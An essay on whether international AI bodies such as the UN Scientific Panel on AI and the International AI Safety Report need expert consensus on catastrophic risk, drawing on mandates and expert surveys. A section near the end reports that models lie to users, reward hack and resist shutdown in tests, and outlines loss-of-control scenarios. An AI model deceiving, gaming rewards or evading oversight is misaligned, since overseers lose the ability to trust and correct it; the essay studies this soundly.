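# Do international AI bodies need expert consensus on catastrophic risk?

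## What are international AI bodies asked to do, and do their mandates require consensus?

International AI bodies are the panels, forums and organisations through which governments jointly study artificial intelligence, agree on rules for it or oversee its development. In 2026, nearly all of their work is study and discussion. Two bodies do the main scientific work. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a periodic review of research that began with a summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. A world body with the power to license AI developers or inspect their data centres has only been proposed.

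Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and about how soon. The frequent talk of "scientific consensus" around both bodies encourages the idea that they can do little until researchers agree. Whether that is right depends first on each body's mandate, meaning the tasks and limits in its founding document.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from misuse (such as a terrorist group using AI to help make a pathogen), accidents, or AI systems that act against their instructions. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defined loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the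 UN Panel. Neither the UN resolution nor the procedures that govern the Safety Report use the word "catastrophic".

Evidence about such dangers is thin and tends to arrive late. In the same edition, Bengio called the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on little evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may catch society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the risk of acting early slightly differently, warning that governments may entrench interventions that do not work. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put more weight on the risk of waiting. In the summary of its first report, it wrote that policymakers need evidence to decide well,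 but that by the time it exists "it might be too late".

Agreement in a scientific field normally rests on accumulated evidence, so requiring a body to have expert agreement before it acts in practice settles the dilemma in favor of waiting. Waiting may sometimes be the better choice, but it has drawbacks too. The dilemma is much milder for a body that only writes reports, because describing weak evidence as weak does not lock in any decision.

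### Three things called consensus

People in this debate use "consensus" to mean three different things, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Expert consensus is general agreement among the relevant researchers, based on accumulated evidence. It need not be unanimous, and no meeting is held to declare it. Experts can also agree on one part of a question but not another. In early 2025, for example, Bengio reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control, but wide disagreement about the years ahead.

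Panel agreement means that the members of one body agree on the text that carries their names. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its first report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Forty members can agree on a text while researchers outside the panel remain divided, especially if the draft treats the hard questions lightly. A few members can also prevent a panel from agreeing on something the field regards as settled.

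Government approval is a political act in which states agree on a text. The best-known example is the approval process at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and is the usual model for proposed AI panels. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that representatives of 195 member states approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while scientists write the longer underlying reports. In AI diplomacy, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit, and the UK government (2023) called it a recognition of "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". This agreement among governments did not settle any questions among researchers.

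According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel, the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution "by consensus". In diplomatic usage, this means that the Assembly adopted it without a vote, as the official record shows. A newspaper reader could easily mistake the phrase for a statement about science.

The comparison with climate makes the three kinds of agreement easier to confuse. United Nations University (2025), the UN's research and teaching arm, discusses the UN Panel together with the IPCC and other "scientific consensus mechanisms". Climate science today has a strong expert consensus, author teams that agree on their chapters, and governments that approve the summaries, so someone who starts from that example will naturally assume that an AI panel needs all three.

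### Consensus as a product

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared before either body had published anything. It lists eight functions that international institutions might serve, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing power, and groups them into four institutional models. Bengio and ten other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities wrote the paper.

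"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" meaning the most capable systems of the day), an assessment body that would review and report evidence but make no rules. The paper offers as precedents the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. Expert consensus is the Commission's intended product, since the paper's chart of functions gives it the job to "build consensus on opportunities and risks".

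Ho and colleagues base their case for the Commission on the significant disagreement among experts, which they argue may get worse as AI systems multiply and their effects grow. Some dangers may call for international action before they materialise, but states cannot easily prepare for them together without a shared account of where the technology might be going, or even an outline of the possibilities. An internationally representative group of experts could take a first step towards such an account by working through the evidence. On this reasoning, governments would not need expert consensus before founding the Commission, because its work is meant to help produce that consensus.

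Ho and colleagues warn that a Commission, particularly one with broad political representation, "may not be able to build scientific consensus effectively". One reason they give is that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce and its subject changed quickly, whereas a single IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They also note that if member states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could influence the body's work, and AI has no established discipline like climate science to counter them. Broad membership makes a body more acceptable but may also make meaningful agreement harder to reach.

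The paper suggests that the Commission could organise workshops, publish research agendas and write a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES did, so that separate strands of research use the same terms. It also acknowledges that events may move too fast for this, in which case looser advisory panels with less political authority might work better. None of these proposals makes agreement a precondition. But a body meant to build consensus has a weakness that one meant to report the state of knowledge does not: it can fail simply because experts continue to disagree.

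The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states put them into practice and possibly monitor compliance. Similar bodies include the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Agreement matters earlier for this kind of body, because Ho and colleagues think that broad agreement about the risks, or at least agreement among the states at the frontier of AI, may help persuade states to join. They also think it may be difficult to get states to adopt the standards without "global consensus on AI risks", and they expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

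States join such an organisation, adopt its standards and admit its inspectors, so it most directly needs agreement among governments. Expert consensus matters to the extent that it influences governments, and other things can influence them too. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest. Ho and colleagues also mention making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation, and restricting imports from countries without certification.

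The other two models depend on consensus even less. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for vaccines. Its members would need a strong understanding of the risks of the models they share, because a system that is useful to a hospital may also help an attacker. An AI Safety Project, patterned on the physics laboratory CERN, would gather researchers, computing power and access to leading models for technical safety work. Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, Ho and colleagues expect the project to start with a few risk-conscious actors, such as the US and UK governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups, and to widen its membership later. They also see the Safety Project as a natural partner for the Commission, since one institution could then both do the missing research and review it.

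Pouget and colleagues make a stronger claim for shared understanding, writing that it "has been a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, though it never guaranteed cooperation. This is a serious argument for expert consensus. If they are right about the history, we shouldn't expect much collective action on AI without considerable scientific agreement. But they are describing a precondition for progress in policy, and they conclude that the world should set up assessment processes now to build the agreement it lacks.

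### The Safety Report's founding terms

The Safety Report originated in a statement by the summit's chair, not in a treaty or UN resolution. The chair issued the statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), on 2 November 2023. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The report was meant to build "a shared science-based understanding" of the risks. Its writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

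An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100. Governments take part by nominating members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. For the 2026 edition the nominees came from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat. The UK government (2025) promised to keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

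The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the working rules, which date from February 2024 and deal with consensus more explicitly than the UN's founding text does. Reports should "clearly state where expert consensus exists" and explain "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". The Chair and secretariat "will work to reach consensus" among the advisory panel's members, but if they fail, the Chair decides. Members who still object may put their differing views in a footnote or an appendix. The Chair has the final say over scope, writers and wording, and no government approval is required.

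The 2024 rules were plainly written in the expectation that experts would disagree and should produce a report anyway. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and hoped their work would help the international community move towards greater consensus. Their disagreement did not breach the mandate under the 2024 rules.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. They did this partly to complement the UN Panel and partly because uncertainty about emerging risks is high, which in Bengio's view makes careful analysis especially valuable. They chose to give more of the report to the part of the subject where the evidence is least settled,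 which suggests they did not think their work required agreement.

### What resolution 79/325 contains

The UN Panel took longer to set up and has a firmer legal basis. An advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel, and member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over its terms, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process". The General Assembly adopted the terms as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. The Assembly appointed the members for three years in February 2026, and in March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July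 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The first paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directs the Panel to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This means one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, plus thematic briefs if the Panel thinks them necessary. The guiding principles are "independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation". Members serve in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

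The resolution does not contain the words "consensus" or "disagreement". The Assembly set no voting rule, no procedure for dissent and no level of certainty that a finding must reach before the Panel may publish it. Governments do not sign off on the Panel's text. According to the United Nations, the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

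The resolution's only passage about reaching agreement concerns diplomats. The same resolution created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presents its report to governments and other participants. In paragraph 8, the UN General Assembly instructed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Governments cannot edit the Panel's report, but they can decline to renew the Panel, because paragraph 12 lets the Assembly decide, during a review of the Global Digital Compact, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference.

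During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, wanted the Panel to "avoid focusing on the building of consensus outcomes" (ECNL, 2025). It preferred the British practice of being explicit about where experts agree and where they do not. In the resolution, the Assembly did not instruct the Panel either to focus on building consensus or to avoid doing so.

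In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as being to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Some press coverage left out the disagreements. In *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, an article for the technology site eWeek, Shein (2026) writes that the Panel "may document scientific consensus only, not prescribe policy". Shein probably meant that the Panel may only document and not prescribe, but the sentence as printed is wrong. The error matters here because a panel confined to consensus would have to leave out most of what researchers dispute about catastrophic risk.

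The critical Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* makes a smaller error in the other direction by describing the mandate as "explicitly" covering consensus and disagreements. This is explicit in the Panel's account of its mandate but not in the resolution. The Panel's interpretation is sensible, because nobody can honestly synthesise conflicting research without reporting the conflict, but a later Panel could give that interpretation more or less weight.

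The Assembly did restrict the Panel's subject matter. The preamble confines its activities "to the non-military domain", a limit that states tightened as they negotiated. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase only described the Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. By the draft of 17 July, the limit applied to the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue, and it remained that way.

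The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot assess some catastrophic risks because its mandate excludes the military domain. Its first report left out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, and it treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The Panel can examine whether AI would help a terrorist cell make a pathogen, which it lists as an open question, but not whether AI would help an army do so. An AI failure in a nuclear command system would presumably be excluded too. Even unanimous agreement among experts would not allow the Panel to address these matters. The Safety Report's procedures contain no comparable exclusion.

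Nothing in the resolution stops the Panel from reporting if its members don't converge. One can still argue that consensus is an unwritten condition, since the Assembly created the Panel "to promote scientific understanding" and attached it to a forum where governments are supposed to find common ground. Forty separate opinions might satisfy the letter of the first paragraph but would be of little use. Member states surely hope that the Panel's work will lead to some convergence, but the resolution doesn't make that a condition for reporting.

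The table shows what each body is asked to do and whether its mandate requires consensus. The four models that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 have no founding documents, so their entries follow the proposal.

| Body | Type | What counts as fulfilling its mandate | Does the text make expert agreement a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Assessment body | A yearly, evidence-based, non-prescriptive report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain | No. The resolution does not mention consensus, and the Panel reads its task as covering disagreements too |
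| Safety Report | Assessment body | Up-to-date reviews of research that show where experts agree, and where and why they do not | No. The Chair decides if the advisory panel cannot agree, and members may record dissent |
| Global Dialogue | Intergovernmental forum | Yearly meetings and, in 2027, consultations on common understandings | No. The agreement it seeks is among governments |
| Commission on Frontier AI (proposed) | Assessment body | Expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Not at the start, but lasting disagreement would mean failure |
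| Advanced AI Governance Organization (proposed) | Rule-setting body | Standards that states adopt, help in applying them and possibly monitoring | No. Agreement among states about the risks would make them likelier to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (proposed) | Access partnership | Wider access to advanced AI without the spread of dangerous capabilities | No. Members need a strong understanding of the risks |
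| AI Safety Project (proposed) | Research project | Technical work that makes AI more reliable and harder to misuse | No. A few risk-conscious actors could begin it |

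## How far do experts agree about catastrophic AI risk, and on what evidence?

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has to wait for experts to agree, but both have to describe what experts think, which is hard to establish. The usual method is a survey. Most AI researchers who answer these surveys think a catastrophe is possible, but the typical respondent thinks it unlikely. Their estimates depend a good deal on whom the surveyors ask and how they word the question.

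### Early surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It contacted about 20,000, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to the worst outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

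Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

Responses varied widely around these medians. More than a third of respondents (38%) gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

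From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people discussed threats to humanity and estimated how likely they were. Some were experts on the threats, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median estimate was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. For human extinction, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. On both questions, the experts' median was more than five times the superforecasters', even though the groups had months to persuade each other.

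Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), which is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111 people, two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage about AI.

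The answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge without anyone intending it. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed with the statement about switching systems off and 51% agreed with the one about self-preservation.

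Field also found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but reporting either result alone would be misleading.

Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers,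 and people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary. The reading passages also hardly changed anyone's mind, though one would expect a little instruction to have more effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 wave, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

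Forecasters estimated the risk under two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Experts who agree about how dangerous a given system would be can therefore report very different risks because they expect different rates of progress. Those expectations are themselves uncertain. In the previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's forecast for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work centred on 2050, with a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039 and a 25% chance of it arriving after 2065.

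*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts resolved all their differences, they would still be very unsure.

A June 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see the group's results and answer again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel had 272 members from 37 countries. The study team's *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual.

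The two studies measured different things, although the MIT result sounds far more alarming than LEAP's. The MIT definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a run of AI-assisted fraud could meet it without killing anyone. For comparison, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
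| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit in two versions, 100 years in the third | 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
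| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| MIT Delphi panel, 2026 (IDM) | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

### What moves the figures

Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Katja Grace, who led the survey, addresses this concern in an FAQ on its methods. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive people away. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence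 that the result did not come from people who were already worried, though it can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered the original question. The wording differed slightly and the poll took place more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of any wider group.

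The wording of a question affects the answers at least as much. One version of the AI Impacts question asked about catastrophes caused by AI advances, and another asked only about those caused by human inability to control AI. The second kind can't be more probable, because the first includes it. Yet 51% of those asked the narrow question put the probability at 10% or more, against 47% of those asked the broad one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the narrow question still should not have drawn higher estimates. The same survey's median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation, even though these are nearly the same event.

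The most extreme case concerns the format of the answer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier experiment on the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts figures, because researchers have observed the effect only once and because many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which would be odd if "5%" were just a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. This is a fair reply for the survey as a whole, but it is less reassuring about the difference between, say, 0.1% and 2%, the range in which many sceptics' estimates fall.

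Critics also object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that these questions promote a speculative worry and draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. A survey that asked only about misinformation would also be slanted.

The level of agreement also depends on which experts are counted. In Field's sample, safety researchers disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Nobody has a neutral way to decide which of these groups to count. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work but, as Grace and colleagues point out, they are not experts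 in forecasting. Superforecasters have that expertise, but few of them build AI. Whether a terrorist could turn an AI system's advice into a working pathogen is largely a question for biologists, and none of these groups specialises in how well governments would respond.

### Possibility, probability, route and remedy

Experts agree most widely that an AI catastrophe is possible. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and in Field's, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned. Some well-known sceptics don't put the chance at zero either. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who founded AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess but describes doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A panel could safely report that most surveyed researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

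An international body could not put a number on the risk and claim expert consensus for it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates in September, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, gave 10% to 20% and added that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". These are famous people rather than a sample of experts, and they don't all mean the same thing by doom, but estimates also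 vary in surveys that define the outcome more carefully.

Experts also differ about how a catastrophe would happen. They broadly recognise two paths, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it, but weigh them differently. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many loss-of-control arguments assume that AI systems will seek power, but respondents were less sure of this. Of eleven traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043, they rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only one with a median below even odds. LEAP's forecasters, who considered harm on the smaller scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion, most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems,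 which are outside the UN Panel's mandate.

Most researchers want more AI safety research, but they disagree about whether AI progress should slow down. Seventy per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research topics, includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk. But when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 39% a faster one and 27% the current speed.

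Some campaigners want to stop the development of superintelligence, not just slow it down. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a call to prohibit it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. They too make consensus a condition, but they would require developers, rather than international bodies, to wait for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the United States and China could lead such a halt.

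The first two kinds of agreement are easily confused. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. The surveys support this claim if "significant" means worth working on, but not if it means probable, or if it means that most researchers find misalignment the most worrying route to catastrophe.

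### The evidence behind the estimates

In a typical laboratory test of deception, researchers give a model a goal and set up the situation so that lying or concealment would help achieve it. To test for resistance to shutdown, they give the model information that someone is about to switch it off and record whether it interferes. Scher and colleagues point to many documented cases of misbehaviour, inside and outside the laboratory. Models lie to users and "reward hack" (exploit an unintended shortcut to satisfy the letter of a task) despite their developers' best efforts to stop them.

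Results of this kind show that developers can't yet reliably control how their systems behave. A sceptic can accept that and still object that the experimenters built the situation, that the model had no real power, and that a far more capable successor might behave better or worse. A test that finds no bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because the model may be safe or the test may have missed the circumstances in which it isn't.

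The complaint about artificial set-ups doesn't apply to real-world incidents. Axios notes recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously. These show that people can temporarily lose control of a system in ordinary use, but none came close to causing mass death, so forecasters must still extrapolate from small harms to a very large one. It is also unclear whether an incident should raise or lower the estimate. Some LEAP forecasters expect warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, in which case incidents now could reduce the risk later in the century.

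The 2026 Safety Report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. For that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight. The evidence on how fast this is happening comes from capability trends, and forecasters have fairly clearly underestimated the pace. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human. When LEAP's April 2026 wave opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

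The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern when it checked the 2022 tournament's forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

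The data don't show that the more worried group deserves more trust about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risk. Capability is necessary for most of the feared outcomes, but we can't tell from a trend in capability what a system will do with it. The trend does affect how much weight to give each of LEAP's two scenarios, and experts see five times as much risk in the rapid-progress scenario as in the other.

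The remaining evidence is argument. Scher and colleagues argue roughly as follows. An AI system's behaviour comes from training, rather than from rules engineers write by hand, and training adjusts billions of numbers whose workings are still mostly opaque. Nobody can therefore be sure of giving a system a particular goal. Companies are trying to build systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task, and AI that does AI research could shorten the last stage to months or a few years. Such a system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. It might then kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

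The debate relies heavily on theory because only theory deals directly with systems that don't exist yet. Its weakness is that some of its steps can't be tested in advance. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far harder problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure.

### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Two people can respond correctly to the same finding and end up further apart. Suppose a laboratory result is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each person should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. Someone who began with a probability of 0.12% would move to about 1.2%, while someone who began at 20% would move to about 71%, widening the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 70. The result would have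 to be about 200 times as likely in the catastrophic world to bring the first person up to 20%.

In practice they would also argue about the factor of ten. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may see a deceptive answer as an ordinary bug to fix, while someone who thinks of it as an agent sees an early sign of what they fear. Enough independent evidence would eventually bring them to agree, but some of the most decisive evidence might come only from a catastrophe.

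The starting numbers in that example come from a real attempt to reduce the disagreement, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading background material and debating online and on video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit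 the project's arguments for the limited change in their views.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that an answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Small numbers are to be expected here, because if both sides foresaw that one question would bring them together, they would already disagree less.

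The two groups also differed on what would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the evidence that would reassure or alarm one group would therefore not affect the other.

The two groups disagreed partly because they held different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The choice of starting point can greatly change the estimated risk. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with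 a probability of 80%, its chance is about 33%. If survival requires five such things to go right, the chance of catastrophe is about 67%. Sceptics tend to picture the problem in the first way. One reader of the institute's full report noticed that the concerned group put the second way at the start of its own summary, and that the sceptics left it out when they described the concerned group's position.

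The experiment was small, and members of the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended the concerned experts. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, so the experiment mostly set specialists against generalists and doesn't show what would have happened between two groups of AI researchers. It also took place in spring 2023, before most of the evidence that people now argue about. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views, and repeating the exercise today would test that better than anything from 2023.

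The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked instead about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI was then 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

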